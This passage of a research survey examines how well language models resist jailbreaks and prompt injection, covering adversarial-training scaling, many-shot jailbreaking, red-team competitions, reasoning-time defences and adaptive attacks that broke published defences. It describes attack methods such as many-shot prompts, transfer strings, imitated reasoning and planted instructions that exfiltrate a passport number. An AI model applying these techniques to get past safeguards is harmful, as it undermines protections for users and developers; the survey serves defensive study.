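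Moving the attack string away from the end of the input tests whether adversarial training has taught a model more than the string's position. Large models lost reliable protection only when the string was at the very start of the text, but some small models improved slowly or stopped improving even when it was nine-tenths of the way through. On the harmlessness task, the smallest Qwen2.5 model got no protection from its training once the string had moved, as would be expected if it had learned only to resist attacks at the end of its input.

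Training a model to resist one type of attack can even make it more vulnerable to another. In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) compared Qwen3-4B, a small chat model, with a version further trained with reinforcement learning against attacks in ordinary language. The extra training cut the success rate of PAIR, which rewrites requests in ordinary language, from 98% to 75%, but raised that of GCG from 36% to 67%.

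### The offence-defence slope

To compare the two sides, Howe and colleagues plotted the attack compute per input at which GCG succeeds on 2% of inputs against defence compute. An attacker who spends that much on each of fifty inputs can expect about one success. On the plot's logarithmic axes, a straight line with slope *s* means

$$A = k\,D^{s}$$

where *A* is the attack compute, *D* the defence compute and *k* a constant that depends on the model.

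Suppose the slope is 0.5, a figure chosen only for illustration. If the defender doubles *D* ten times, multiplying it by 1,024, the attacker needs 1,024^0.5 = 32 times as much computation to keep the same success rate. After another ten doublings, *D* is about a million times its original value, and the attacker needs about a thousand times its original computation.

The slopes were below 1 for every model size in the study, and lower still when the attacker used a method or position that the training had not covered. For any one model, then, the attacker gains an advantage over adversarial training if both sides increase their compute at the same rate.

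The slope, however, describes how compute requirements grow, not which side uses more compute in total. The developer trains a model once to protect it against all attackers, while in these experiments the attacker has to search again for each input. A developer facing many attackers could therefore use less compute than they do combined for quite a while, even with a slope of 0.5. Shared attack strings that work on many requests would reduce this advantage.

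Howe and colleagues nevertheless think that defence might win in the long run, because larger models take more computation to attack at the same level of defence compute, which puts their lines higher in the plot. Each model's line is shallow, but a developer who moves to a larger model every year or two, instead of continuing to train the same one, can follow a path across the lines that is steeper than any of them.

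### How the cost of defence grows with size

The argument depends on how much more defence compute a larger model needs. In October 2026 Canale measured this using the data Howe and colleagues had published from their runs. Canale preregistered the reanalysis, committing publicly to the method and analysis code before looking at the results. This matters because researchers in this field can choose among many thresholds and tasks.

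Canale took eight Pythia models, from 7.6 million to 2.6 billion weights, with two training runs each on the spam task. The cost of defence was all the computation used, including the search for attacks, until a 128-step GCG attack succeeded on at most 10% of emails. The rate also had to stay there at the next test, and accuracy on ordinary emails had to remain within two percentage points of its starting value. All 16 runs got there. With *N* for the number of weights, the fitted cost was

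$$D \propto N^{0.60}$$

with a 95% interval of 0.42 to 0.78 for the exponent. A model 100 times larger needs about 100^0.60, or 16, times the defence compute. The ends of the interval give 7 and 36 times. Pretraining compute for Pythia grows in direct proportion to size, so defence takes up a shrinking share of it, from about 0.3% for the smallest model to 0.03% for the largest. In training examples the cost actually falls, and a model 100 times larger needs about a seventh as many.

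The result held under the variations Canale registered. Changing the target from 10% to 5% gave an exponent of 0.58, and changing it to 20% gave 0.47. The exponents for the other tasks were 0.35 for film reviews, 0.40 for passwords and 0.49 for word lengths, though the last was too uncertain for a firm conclusion. But after training on random strings, no model of any size got GCG's success rate down to 10%, and the lowest rates were between 15% and 35%. The exponent of 0.60 therefore applies only when the model is trained on an attack like the one it will face.

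The exponent is less certain than its interval suggests because the training schedule varied with model size. To use similar amounts of computation at each size, Howe and colleagues trained the smallest model for 60 rounds and the largest for 5, and they strengthened the attack more slowly for the small models. The small models may therefore have needed more computation than they would have on the large models' schedule, which would make the exponent look too low. The four smallest models did share a schedule, but the estimate from them alone ranges from −0.37 to 0.87, which is too wide to show whether the exponent is too low.

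### How both results can be true

The slope and Canale's exponent measure different things, which is why a slope below 1 suggests that defence is losing and an exponent below 1 suggests that it is winning. The slope compares levels of training on one model. The exponent compares models of different sizes under an attack with the same number of steps. On a model 100 times larger, each step takes 100 times as much compute, so the attacker needs 100 times as much, while the defender needs 16 times as much.

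A rough formula can combine the two, if one assumes that the slope *s* is the same at every size and ignores the difference between a 2% and a 10% target:

$$A \propto N^{\,1-0.6s}\,D^{\,s}$$

For a fixed model, *N* is constant, so only the slope matters. If *D* grows as *N*^0.6, the exponents of *N* add up to 1, so attack compute grows in proportion to model size, as in Canale's comparison. The table again uses the illustrative slope of 0.5.

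| What the developer does | Defence compute | Attack compute for the same success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps the model and doubles its adversarial training ten times | 1,024 times | 32 times |
| Makes the model 100 times larger and trains it to resist the same number of attack steps | 16 times | 100 times |
| Makes the model 100 times larger and spends the same share of pretraining compute on defence | 100 times | about 250 times |

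In the last row, the compute the attacker needs grows faster than the compute the defender needs, even though the slope at each size is only 0.5. This happens with any positive slope as long as Canale's exponent is below 1. If the exponent were 1, both would grow equally fast, and if it were above 1, larger models would favour the attacker.

However, a factor of 100 in the 250-fold increase in the table's last row comes from the larger model using more compute per step. The attacker needs only about 2.5 times as many steps.

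### What the long-run argument assumes

An attack that takes few steps avoids most of this computation. Ehghaghi and colleagues measured how much computation three attacks needed to succeed on half of HarmBench's 200 standard requests, using Qwen2.5 chat models with 0.5, 3 and 7 billion weights. The table shows the computation in trillions of operations, with the success rate after ten steps in brackets.

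| Attack | 0.5 billion | 3 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 20 (99%) | 174 (81%) | 400 (73%) |
| PAIR | 16 (99%) | 34 (97%) | 39 (97%) |
| Ready-made templates | 8 (99%) | 13 (98%) | 23 (94%) |

GCG took 20 times as much compute against the largest model as against the smallest, only slightly more than the increase in model size. Templates, which wrap the request in one of eight standard disguises, took 2.8 times as much. The increase for templates was smaller partly because the totals include running a judge model of fixed size at every step, which makes attacks that use little compute look less sensitive to model size than they are. The judge's compute doesn't affect success rates, though, and the success rate for templates barely changed with model size. An attacker facing the largest model would use a template, which takes about a seventeenth as much compute as GCG.

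Ehghaghi and colleagues allowed each attack ten steps, which is very few for GCG, and the models had only their developer's own safety training. Their results therefore don't contradict those of Howe and colleagues, who trained models specifically against the attack they tested. But the results suggest that larger models may take more compute to attack mostly when the attack uses a compute-heavy search.

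The long-run argument also depends on the attacker having to run the search on the target itself. A transfer attack avoids this by running the search on a small open model. Ehghaghi and colleagues took GCG strings from the smallest Qwen2.5 model and tried them on Qwen3-8B, a newer model sixteen times as large, where the strings worked on 15% of requests. More searching soon stopped helping, so transfer is a limited workaround, but it takes very little compute.

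The trend may not continue in larger models. The largest model in Howe and colleagues' plots has fewer than 12 billion weights, and the largest in Canale's analysis has 2.6 billion. In Canale's data the exponent appears to rise with model size, but the effect is not statistically significant. Such a rise would be expected if the compute needed for defence had several components that grew at different rates. The slowest-growing components would dominate in small models and the fastest-growing in large ones, so an exponent fitted to small models would be too low for large ones.

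Canale saw such a rise in a separate experiment on other faults, applying the same training method to Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 to 72 billion weights. Over the whole range, the amount of training needed to correct false answers scaled with model size with an exponent of −0.05. For answers that express risky wishes, such as a desire for power, the exponent was 0.48. Near 72 billion weights, though, the estimated exponents were 1.15 and 0.99 respectively, with wide margins of error. Neither fault is a jailbreak, but if adversarial training behaved in the same way, the defender's advantage from size would disappear near that size. Canale makes no claim about today's leading models.

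The plots include the compute used for adversarial training but not the compute used to pretrain the larger model. This is fair if developers build larger models anyway, as they have done so far, but someone who wanted a larger model only as a defence would also need to count the pretraining compute, which is substantial. Howe and colleagues also point out that more capable models are more attractive targets, so attackers may be willing to spend more on them, which the plots don't account for.

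The defender's methods could improve as well. GCG takes a lot of computation to generate training attacks, and the 2024 methods that search inside the model need perhaps a tenth to a few hundredths as much, or less. Long attack strings also take a lot of memory and time to find, but the theoretical analysis in *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks* (2025) implies that it is enough to train on strings whose length grows as the square root of the attacker's. If an attacker makes the strings 100 times longer, the defender has to make the training strings only 10 times longer. The theory covers only attacks that add a string to the end of the prompt, and the paper accompanies it with GCG experiments on five models.

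Reducing the compute needed to find attacks by a constant factor moves a model's line in the plot to the left without making it steeper. With a slope of 0.5, a defender who finds attacks with 100 times less compute, and puts all the savings into more training, raises the compute an attacker needs tenfold. Howe and colleagues think searching inside the model might also change the slope, which would matter far more as compute budgets grow, but they did not test this.

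## 2024 to 2026: whether more capable models and longer reasoning resist better

The controlled experiments varied a model's size and little else, mostly on small classifiers. But people hoped larger models would resist jailbreaks because they would be more capable, and a model that understands a conversation well should notice when somebody is trying to trick it. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about breaking models for the UK government's AI Security Institute, Davies (2025) recalled that people in the early days of the field expected that once models got a bit smarter, nobody would be able to get harmful answers out of them.

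Since 2024, models have become more capable through both better training and more reasoning compute, the computation a model spends thinking before it answers. There is more evidence that reasoning compute helps models resist attacks than there is for better training, but less of it concerns jailbreaks than one might expect.

### Many-shot jailbreaking

A new ability can give attackers something new to exploit. During 2023, the amount of text a model could read at once grew from about 4,000 tokens, the length of a long essay, to as many as 10 million. *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (Anil, Durmus and colleagues, 2024) described an attack that relies on long prompts. The attacker fills the prompt with invented exchanges in which an assistant gives harmful answers, then adds the real request at the end. The model continues the pattern. The attack had no effect on Claude 2.0 with five examples but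 worked consistently with 256. On a test of malevolent personality traits, about 128 examples were enough for the attack to work on all five models tested, including GPT-4.

The effect of adding examples follows a power law:

$$-\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log P(\text{harmful answer}\mid n\text{ examples})\big] = C\,n^{-\alpha}+K$$

The left side is large when the harmful answer is unlikely and zero when it is certain. *C* sets how unlikely the answer is at the start, α is how fast the model learns from the examples, and *K* is a floor that the left side can't go below, however many examples are added. *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025) found the same relationship in Llama 3.1 8B, a newer open model.

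Anil and colleagues found similar power laws on harmless tasks such as trivia questions. The attack therefore probably relies on the general ability to learn from examples in a prompt, which developers want to keep. When they compared Claude 2.0 models of several sizes, the larger ones tended to have a higher α and to need fewer examples for the attack to work. This is one of the clearest cases of greater ability making a model easier to attack.

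Safety training raised *C* but left α almost unchanged. If *K* is zero and the attacker needs to bring the left side down to some level *t*, the number of examples required is

$$n=\left(\frac{C}{t}\right)^{1/\alpha}$$

If α is one half, an illustrative value, doubling *C* means that the attacker needs four times as many examples. If α is 1, the attacker needs only twice as many. Training on the attack itself, using prompts with up to ten examples, likewise forced attackers to use longer prompts but did not stop them. That may be enough if the context window is short, but not if it can hold several novels. Attackers can also shorten the prompt again by combining the method with another jailbreak.

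The attack did not get stronger with every new model, however. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, tried it on o1-preview and o1-mini, two OpenAI models that reason before answering. It succeeded on less than 5% of harmful requests, although OpenAI hadn't trained the models to resist it. With the requests in the past tense, the rate reached 25%, but many of those answers were arguably harmless. Anil and colleagues cut the attack's success rate on Claude 2.0 from 61% to 2% by placing a written warning before and after a prompt with 205 examples. They did not test how the warning affects ordinary use.

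### Competitions with human attackers

Results from a single attack reveal little about how capability affects resistance overall, since another attack may show the opposite effect. Competitions give a broader picture because people can try any attack they like. In March and April 2025, Gray Swan AI and the UK AI Security Institute invited the public to attack 22 leading models for a share of $171,800. The models acted as agents, able to take actions with simulated tools, such as looking up a patient's records. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts across 44 scenarios, of which more than 62,000 succeeded. Every model failed repeatedly on every type of forbidden behaviour.

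Attackers succeeded in 5.7% of sessions when they typed to the agent directly, as in a jailbreak, and in 27.1% when they hid instructions in material the agent would read. The competition's results are therefore at least as informative about prompt injection as about jailbreaks.

The organisers compared robustness with scores on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. More capable models were slightly more robust on average, but with many exceptions. GPT-4.5 was about ten times the size of GPT-4o and scored much higher on standard tests, yet it was not proportionally harder to attack. Two other OpenAI models, o3-mini and o4-mini, had similar abilities but very different robustness.

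Davies showed a plot of these competition data, and the published summary of the talk gives an R² of 0.097 for the link between capability and resistance. This means that a straight-line relationship with a model's test score would account for about 10% of the variation in resistance.

This is weaker evidence than it looks. An R² of 0.097 corresponds to a correlation of 0.31. If the plot contains 22 models, the usual 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from about −0.13 to 0.65, so the data are consistent with anything from no link to a fairly strong one. Several models also come from the same developer, which makes the effective sample smaller.

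Later measurements support the same conclusion, though. *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), describes another contest, in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack 13 leading models and succeeded against all of them. The models' failure rates differed sharply, and the differences did not consistently follow capability.

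*Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, May 2026) reports tests that Cisco, which sells AI security products, ran on 15 commercial models. Attacks that continued over several messages succeeded 24.7% of the time against GPT-5.4, but only about 12% of the time against its smaller versions, Mini and Nano. With roughly 470 attacks per model, a gap this large is unlikely to be due to chance. Rates for Anthropic's models ranged from 11.2% to 16.2%, with no clear advantage for the larger ones. Conley and Chang tested the models without the filters that a finished product may add.

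### When the attacker is a language model

*Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) found a much stronger link, based on more than 600 pairings of an attacking language model with a target model. The researchers first removed the safety training from 22 open models so that they wouldn't refuse to act as attackers. Each attacker then rewrote harmful requests in ordinary language and revised them based on the target's replies, using four existing methods, including PAIR and TAP. The 29 targets ranged from a Llama model with 1 billion weights to OpenAI's o3. An attack counted as successful if any of up to 25 attempts worked.

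Better attackers succeeded more often, and better targets failed less often. What mattered most was the gap between the two. Panfilov and colleagues measured ability with MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, and fitted a curve for each target. The middle curve is

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=1.73\left(\log\frac{a}{1-a}-\log\frac{t}{1-t}\right)-0.79$$

Here *p* is the attack success rate, and *a* and *t* are the exam scores of the attacker and the target. When the scores are equal, the bracket is zero and the success rate is about 31%. If the attacker scores 67% and the target 80%, the target's odds of a right answer are twice the attacker's, and the success rate falls to about 12%.

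Panfilov and colleagues used the curve to predict how human attackers would fare, assuming a score of 89.8% for them. By their formula, such a person would succeed about 11% of the time against a model that scores 95%, and less than 1% of the time against one that scores 99%. This is probably the best quantitative argument for the old expectation. If it is right, people will eventually be unable to jailbreak models with ordinary language because the models will be too capable.

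The prediction's main weakness is that it represents a human attacker by a fixed exam score. As Panfilov and colleagues point out, people learn from each other's successes and carry a trick over from one request to the next. They can also use a language model to help. In the formula, *a* then rises along with *t*, and the gap may not widen. The curve also depends on the method of attack, and the stronger methods in the study kept working at larger gaps. Davies reported that the Institute's attackers had come up with more sophisticated methods each time defenders made progress.

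The curve for vulnerability against capability fits well, with an R² of 0.83, but only after Panfilov and colleagues left out four early Llama models that were far more robust than their exam scores would predict. The range of models tested can explain the contrast with the competition's 0.097. Panfilov and colleagues tested models ranging from very weak to the best available, whereas the competition included only leading models, and a relationship that is obvious over a wide range can disappear within a narrow one. The competition's attackers were also people, and they were often trying to make an agent misuse a tool. The two results are therefore compatible. Very weak models may be easy to trick in ordinary language, while ability explains little of the difference between the leading ones.

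### Separating ability from safety work

The most capable models often come from the companies that spend most on safety. If those models resist attacks better, the safety work may be the reason. This would make capability look more protective than it is, so it casts more doubt on the strong correlation Panfilov and colleagues found than on the weak one in the competition. They suggest that the amount of computation used for safety training would better measure a model's defences, but developers rarely disclose it.

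Three of the four Llama models were the Llama 2 chat models, which had resisted attacks well in HarmBench at every size but sometimes refuse harmless requests. The fourth, Llama 3 8B, had apparently been through adversarial training. Later Llama models were more capable but less resistant. Heavy safety training evidently affected resistance more than capability did, and a developer could drop that training in the next generation.

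Testing one model at different stages of training gives a cleaner comparison. Ehghaghi and colleagues, whose work on model size was discussed in the previous section, also tested four stages of Tulu 3, an open model with 8 billion weights. The table gives the percentage of HarmBench requests that succeeded within ten steps.

| Attack | Pretraining only | After example conversations | After training on preferred answers | After rewards for verifiably correct answers |
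|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ready-made templates | 100 | 50 | 67 | 90 |
| PAIR | 100 | 42 | 75 | 79 |
| GCG | 100 | 31 | 52 | 54 |

The model was hardest to attack after the second stage, and the two later stages, which were meant to make it more useful, removed much of that protection. Ehghaghi and colleagues think the preference data contained too few attacks, and that rewarding correct answers may have made the model's refusals less reliable. The model's size stayed the same throughout, so the differences must come from the training. This is only one model, but it shows that developers can make a model more useful and less robust at the same time.

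Comparing different kinds of harm within one finished model holds its general ability constant. Davies's team needed about thirty times as long to get one model's help with biological misuse as with other harmful requests. Davies attributed this to the developer's targeted investment in that area, such as extra training and separate classifiers. He drew the same conclusion from a fortyfold rise in attack time between two models released six months apart. Ehghaghi and colleagues found a smaller spread in Qwen3-4B-SafeRL, a small open model with extra safety training. The computation needed to break it varied about fivefold between categories of harm, perhaps because its training data covered some categories much better than others.

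A more capable model might still learn more from the same safety training, as larger models seemed to in some earlier experiments. Testing this would require giving models of different ability identical safety training, which isn't possible in the comparisons of commercial models. Those comparisons do show that ability hasn't been the main source of improvement so far.

### Giving a model more time to think

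Zaremba and colleagues at OpenAI agreed that larger models and more pretraining had brought little robustness, if any, but thought that more compute for reasoning might help. A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps, often called a chain of thought, before answering. This gives it a chance to notice that part of a prompt is a trick.

They varied two things separately. On the defender's side, they asked o1-preview and o1-mini for more or less reasoning, without training them on the attacks or warning them about the method. On the attacker's side, they varied whatever resource the attack used:

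- the number of tokens in a many-shot prompt;
- the number of attempts by another language model, up to 25, with feedback on each failure;
- the number of hostile instructions planted in a web page;
- the amount of optimisation, for an attacker who can alter the model's embeddings directly.

Many of the tests used arithmetic. The model had to solve a sum and ignore all text between two markers, where the attacker could write nearly anything. The attacker tried to make the model answer with 42, the right answer plus one, or the right answer times seven. These goals don't involve dangerous knowledge, but they make it easy to tell whether an attack has worked.

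Attacks succeeded more often when attackers used more resources, and less often when models reasoned for longer. In the many-shot arithmetic tests, the success rate for any fixed amount of attack fell towards zero as reasoning increased. It also reached zero in most of the web-page tests. This happened even though nobody had told the models what attacks to expect. Adversarial training has to anticipate attacks to some extent, whereas extra reasoning improves the model generally, including at its ordinary work.

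Longer reasoning looked less effective against actual jailbreaks. Zaremba and colleagues first applied 35 known jailbreaks to 60 harmful requests and scored each request by the worst tenth of the answers. Robustness rose almost steadily with reasoning, but the list of jailbreaks was fixed, and fixed tests tend to overstate a defence's strength. When they let a language model reword the requests adaptively, it usually succeeded within a few attempts, however long the target reasoned.

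They blamed this on unclear rules more than on weak reasoning. The attacking model would typically remove the sign of bad intent, leaving a question that the target's rules allowed it to answer. For instance, the target refused to explain how to plagiarise without getting caught, but it described how people had plagiarised in the past, in general terms that would also help a teacher. The judge counted that as a success for the attacker. This explanation seems fair for such mild cases, and it means the measured success rate is too high. It also means more thinking can't solve the problem when the rules permit an answer that is useful to an attacker, because a model that follows them perfectly will give that answer.

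Zaremba and colleagues also asked 40 people to attack o1-preview at five levels of reasoning, without telling them which level they faced. The attackers found 20 successful prompts at each level. The researchers then tested each level on the 80 prompts found at the other four.

| Reasoning level | 1 (least) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 (most) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average attempts per success | 11.0 | 16.8 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22.6 |
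| Prompts from other levels that worked | 36% | 30% | 21% | 20% | 19% |

The highest level took about twice as many attempts as the lowest. With only 20 successes per level, the three middle levels are indistinguishable, and the difference between the top and the bottom is only just larger than chance would explain. Doubling the attempts is a real gain, but it falls far short of the near-zero rates in arithmetic.

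### Deliberative alignment

Longer reasoning helps only if the model has something relevant to reason about. Zaremba and colleagues listed four conditions for a safe answer under attack. The model has to tell instructions apart from other text, safety rules have to exist, the model has to know them, and it has to apply them correctly to a case unlike those it trained on. Their experiments address only the last condition.

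OpenAI's way of teaching a model the rules is deliberative alignment, a training method that it described in December 2024. Ordinary refusal training leaves a model to work out the rules from examples. Deliberative alignment also teaches the text of the rules and how to reason from them, roughly as follows:

1. Give a reasoning model a request together with the relevant safety rules, and have it work out in writing how the rules apply before it answers.
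2. Have a second model, which can also see the rules, grade the results, and keep the good ones.
3. Train the model on this reasoning and these answers with the rules removed from the prompt, so that it learns to recall them for itself.
4. Continue with reinforcement learning, rewarding answers that the grader judges to follow the rules.

The method addresses mismatched generalisation, where a model understands a disguised request but never learned to refuse it. A model is more likely to recognise such a request if it first works out what the request means and then compares that meaning with a rule. Zaremba and colleagues printed a chain of thought that shows something like this, in which the model considers the attacker's pattern of wrong answers, recalls that it should ignore the marked text, and solves the sum correctly.

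Deliberative alignment still trains the model on a limited set of cases, and the model may recall the wrong rule or apply the right one badly. It also makes the wording of the rules more important. Zaremba and colleagues compared the model to a judge and the rules to the law. A judge with more time makes fewer mistakes but can't fix loopholes in the law.

### Where longer reasoning does not help

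OpenAI had tested only its own models. Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, repeated the test on 12 open reasoning models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. They set reasoning lengths from 100 to 16,000 tokens, making a model answer at once if it reached the limit and prompting it to continue if it stopped early. The table gives approximate results for some of the models; higher figures mean better resistance.

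| What counts as resisting | Model | 100 tokens | 16,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer ignores a planted instruction | QwQ-32B | 35% | 75% |
| Final answer keeps a secret from the prompt | QwQ-32B | 60% | 80% |
| Final answer refuses a harmful request | Qwen3-8B | 70% | 70% |
| Reasoning itself contains no planted instruction | R1-Qwen-14B | 90% | below 20% |

The first two rows support OpenAI's finding. In both tests the prompt explicitly instructed the model, for example to follow no instructions in the supplied data, and longer reasoning gave the model more opportunity to refer back to that prompt. In the third row, which covers requests that the developer wants the model to refuse, extra reasoning made almost no difference. Wu and colleagues suggest that such requests are often ambiguous, which agrees with OpenAI's explanation. The requests they tested were mostly undisguised,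 so the test is weak evidence on whether reasoning helps a model recognize a disguised request.

The last row covers the reasoning instead of the answer. If every token has some small chance of revealing something harmful, the risk accumulates over a long chain of thought, as an attacker's chances do over repeated attempts. With a chance of one in 10,000 per token, chosen for illustration, the total is 1% after 100 tokens and 80% after 16,000. The result in this row matters for open models and for services that display the reasoning, because an attacker can read a secret or a harmful explanation there even if the final answer is a refusal. It overstates the danger of planted instructions, since a model may well repeat one in its reasoning and then reject it. For harmful requests, the decline was smaller, between 20 and 40 percentage points.

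Hiding the reasoning only partly solves the problem. Wu and colleagues point out that many models now use tools while they reason, so a bad intermediate step can have consequences before there is an answer to check. Attackers may also be able to get a model to reveal reasoning its developer meant to hide.

Attacks can also target the reasoning itself. Zaremba and colleagues found prompts that made a model think less, which brought back weaknesses that longer reasoning had removed. These prompts worked well on o1-mini but much less well on o1-preview, and developers can watch for unusually short reasoning. Unusually long reasoning also often went with failure. At all but the lowest level, attacks succeeded more often in the longest 5% of cases than in typical ones. Sometimes the model got stuck in an unproductive loop, which an attacker might provoke. Difficult cases could also cause both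 the long reasoning and the failure. In the 2025 competition, attackers succeeded with text that imitated a model's own reasoning and made it appear that the model had already approved the request.

In the same competition, reasoning did little to protect commercial models from human attackers. Switching it on made Claude 3.7 Sonnet slightly more robust, and longer reasoning made almost no difference to o3-mini. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* concludes that extra reasoning helps only if the model uses some of it to look for the attack.

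*Get RICH or Die Scaling* proposes that the results vary so much because reasoning helps more when the parts of an attacked input resemble the model's training data. In its experiments, which included models that read images, extra reasoning increased robustness most in models that were already fairly robust, for instance because of adversarial training. Differences in model size did not explain this. If the hypothesis is right, reasoning compute will make training on attacks more valuable rather than replace it, and even a small amount of such training could increase the robustness gained from each token of reasoning.

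### The price in tokens

Lengthening QwQ-32B's reasoning from 100 to 16,000 tokens, a factor of 160, cut the share of planted instructions that the model followed from about 65% to 25%, a factor of 2.6. If the effect were spread evenly over the range, each doubling of the reasoning would reduce successful attacks by about 12%, or about 9% for secrets. These estimates rest on rounded values at the two ends of the range, but they suggest that gaining robustness from thinking alone soon requires much longer reasoning, at least in small open models.

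A developer pays for adversarial training once per model, but pays for reasoning on every request, including the great majority that are harmless. At an illustrative price of $10 per million tokens, 16,000 tokens cost 16 cents and 100 tokens cost a tenth of a cent. For a service that answers a million requests a day, the difference is about $159,000 a day. Safety adds much less to the cost if users want long reasoning anyway, as they often do for difficult work. A developer can also reserve the longest reasoning for requests where a mistake would be serious, as Zaremba and colleagues suggest.

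The clearest measurement from 2026 is Conley and Chang's test of Grok 4.1 Fast, an xAI model that customers can use with or without reasoning. Switching reasoning on cut the success rate of multi-message attacks from 88.3% to 43.5%, and of single-message attacks from 34.2% to 24.0%. If repeated attacks were independent, though, an attacker who made about four multi-message attempts against the reasoning version would still have roughly an 88% chance of succeeding at least once. Even with reasoning, Grok failed more often in multi-message attacks than 12 of the 13 other models tested, so the choice of developer mattered at least as much as the use of reasoning.

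## 2025 to 2026: adversarially trained models against adaptive attackers

Training on attacks still matters for models that reason at length, and the hardest test of that training is an attacker who knows what the developer did. In October 2025 Nasr and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 published defences this way. The developers of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero, but Nasr and colleagues achieved success rates above 90% against most of the 12.

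### Four trained defences

Three of the 12 defences consist of extra training: circuit breakers (from 2024), StruQ and Meta SecAlign. The last two train a model to ignore instructions hidden in the data it is working on. A fourth, Data Sentinel, is a separate model that looks for hidden instructions, and its developers trained it adversarially too. The other eight use special prompts, filters or a comparison between two runs of the same model.

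Nasr and colleagues mostly used two automatic attackers built from language models. The first proposes an attack, receives the result and a score, and tries again, five times per session. Reinforcement learning adjusts its weights between sessions, so it gets better at beating that defence. It also has access to the part of the defence's paper that explains the method. The second attacker keeps a pool of attacks and uses Gemini 2.5 Pro to rewrite the promising ones, with at most 800 queries to the target.

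The reinforcement-learning attacker succeeded on every HarmBench request against circuit breakers and in every case tried against StruQ and Data Sentinel. The search attacker had a 96% success rate against Meta SecAlign in AgentDojo, a set of tasks in which an agent uses tools such as email and a calendar. Meta SecAlign's developers had reported a 2% attack success rate there, using the stored attacks that come with AgentDojo.

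The table shows how models did on 80 AgentDojo scenarios without any external defence. Meta SecAlign is a retrained version of Llama 3.3 70B, so the first two rows show fairly directly what the training achieved. The last column leaves out scenarios where the search failed.

| Model | Stored attack | Adaptive search | Median queries to first success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 35% | 100% | 14 |
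| Meta SecAlign 70B | 5% | 96% | 37 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0% | 75% | 58 |

Adversarial training made the model seven times safer against the stored attack, but it only raised the number of queries the adaptive search needed from 14 to 37, which is very little extra work for an attacker. GPT-5 Mini was the most resistant model, though Nasr and colleagues expected a larger attack budget to break it too.

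Stronger forms of adversarial training than these are possible. Circuit breakers train on harmful answers instead of attacks, and Meta SecAlign's training used injection templates without any tools. Nasr and colleagues compare the results to early work on image classifiers, which became meaningfully robust only when the training loop included a fresh search for attacks, and then only to the kinds of attack in the search. Data Sentinel's failure is more troubling because its developers did train it against an adaptive opponent. The attack that beat it redefined terms in the user's task instead of openly giving a new order, so the detector had little to detect.

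### Why training and fixed tests go badly together

Suppose a model is vulnerable to 100 kinds of attack and training blocks 95 of them. On a fixed list with one attack of each kind, the success rate falls from 100% to 5%. But an attacker needs only one attack that still works. Someone who picks at random from the same list will find one after about 20 tries and can then keep using it.

In most of machine learning, a model that handles familiar inputs well is useful even if it fails on unusual ones, because most users bring familiar ones. Attackers deliberately look for unusual inputs. Nasr and colleagues add that public collections of attacks are small, so a model can easily learn their particular wording. In their experience, defences with near-zero attack success rates on public tests were often among the easiest to break with new attacks.

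Their automatic attackers weren't the strongest available either. They ran an online contest with $20,000 in prizes and more than 500 participants. Both people and the search attacker tried 29 combinations of scenario, model and defence. At least one person succeeded on each combination, while the search succeeded on 69% of them. However, this compares many people's attempts with a single run of a program. Only three people attempted all 29. The best of them succeeded on 75%, and the other two did worse than the search.

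Most individual attempts failed. Without a defence, between 0.2% and 1.4% of submissions against GPT-5 Mini succeeded, depending on the scenario and the amount of reasoning. At a 0.2% success rate, an attacker needs about 350 independent tries for a 50% chance of at least one success. Many entrants were beginners, so a skilled attacker would probably need fewer.

### Google trains Gemini on its own attacks

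*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google trained a commercial model on thousands of strong attacks, a larger project than most academic defences. The paper's attacker plants a message in an email or calendar entry that Gemini will read, to try to make it send out private information from the conversation, such as a passport number. The attacker has never seen the conversation, so the same message has to work on many different ones.

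They built the training data in three steps:

1. Write a large, varied set of conversations in which Gemini uses tools and has access to private information.
2. Run automatic attacks against the model, then have another model turn the successful messages into thousands of new ones.
3. For each successful attack, produce an answer that ignores the planted message and does what the user asked, and train the model on it.

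Google also applied reinforcement learning and used the results in Gemini 2.5. The next table compares Gemini 2.0 Flash, which did not have this training, with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which did. Each figure is the share of unseen conversations in which the attacker's best message stole a passport number. The attacks were run from scratch against each model. The training data included the email tool but not the calendar tool.

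| Attack | Email, 2.0 | Email, 2.5 | Calendar, 2.0 | Calendar, 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAP (a model rewrites the message) | 99.8% | 53.6% | 100% | 94.6% |
| Actor-critic (a second model suggests improvements) | 66.2% | 40.8% | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Beam search (adds random tokens) | 74.8% | 4.2% | 98.6% | 0% |

The fall averages 47 percentage points but varies widely. Attacks that use strings of random tokens nearly stopped working, even when delivered through the calendar. TAP, which writes ordinary language, still succeeded in more than half of the email conversations and almost all of the calendar ones. In 2024, R2D2 had likewise resisted GCG but not TAP. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of adversarial training, because Gemini 2.5 was also a more capable model. Shi and colleagues suspect that its greater capability made it more vulnerable, since a model that follows instructions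 better may also follow planted ones better.

Gemini 2.5 looked much more robust against a fixed set of attacks than against adaptive ones. Shi and colleagues tested 1,799 prompts containing attacks made for Gemini 2.0 and using tools absent from the new model's training. The attacks succeeded 92% of the time on Gemini 2.0 and 18% of the time on Gemini 2.5. They write that without the adaptive tests, they would have overestimated the model's robustness.

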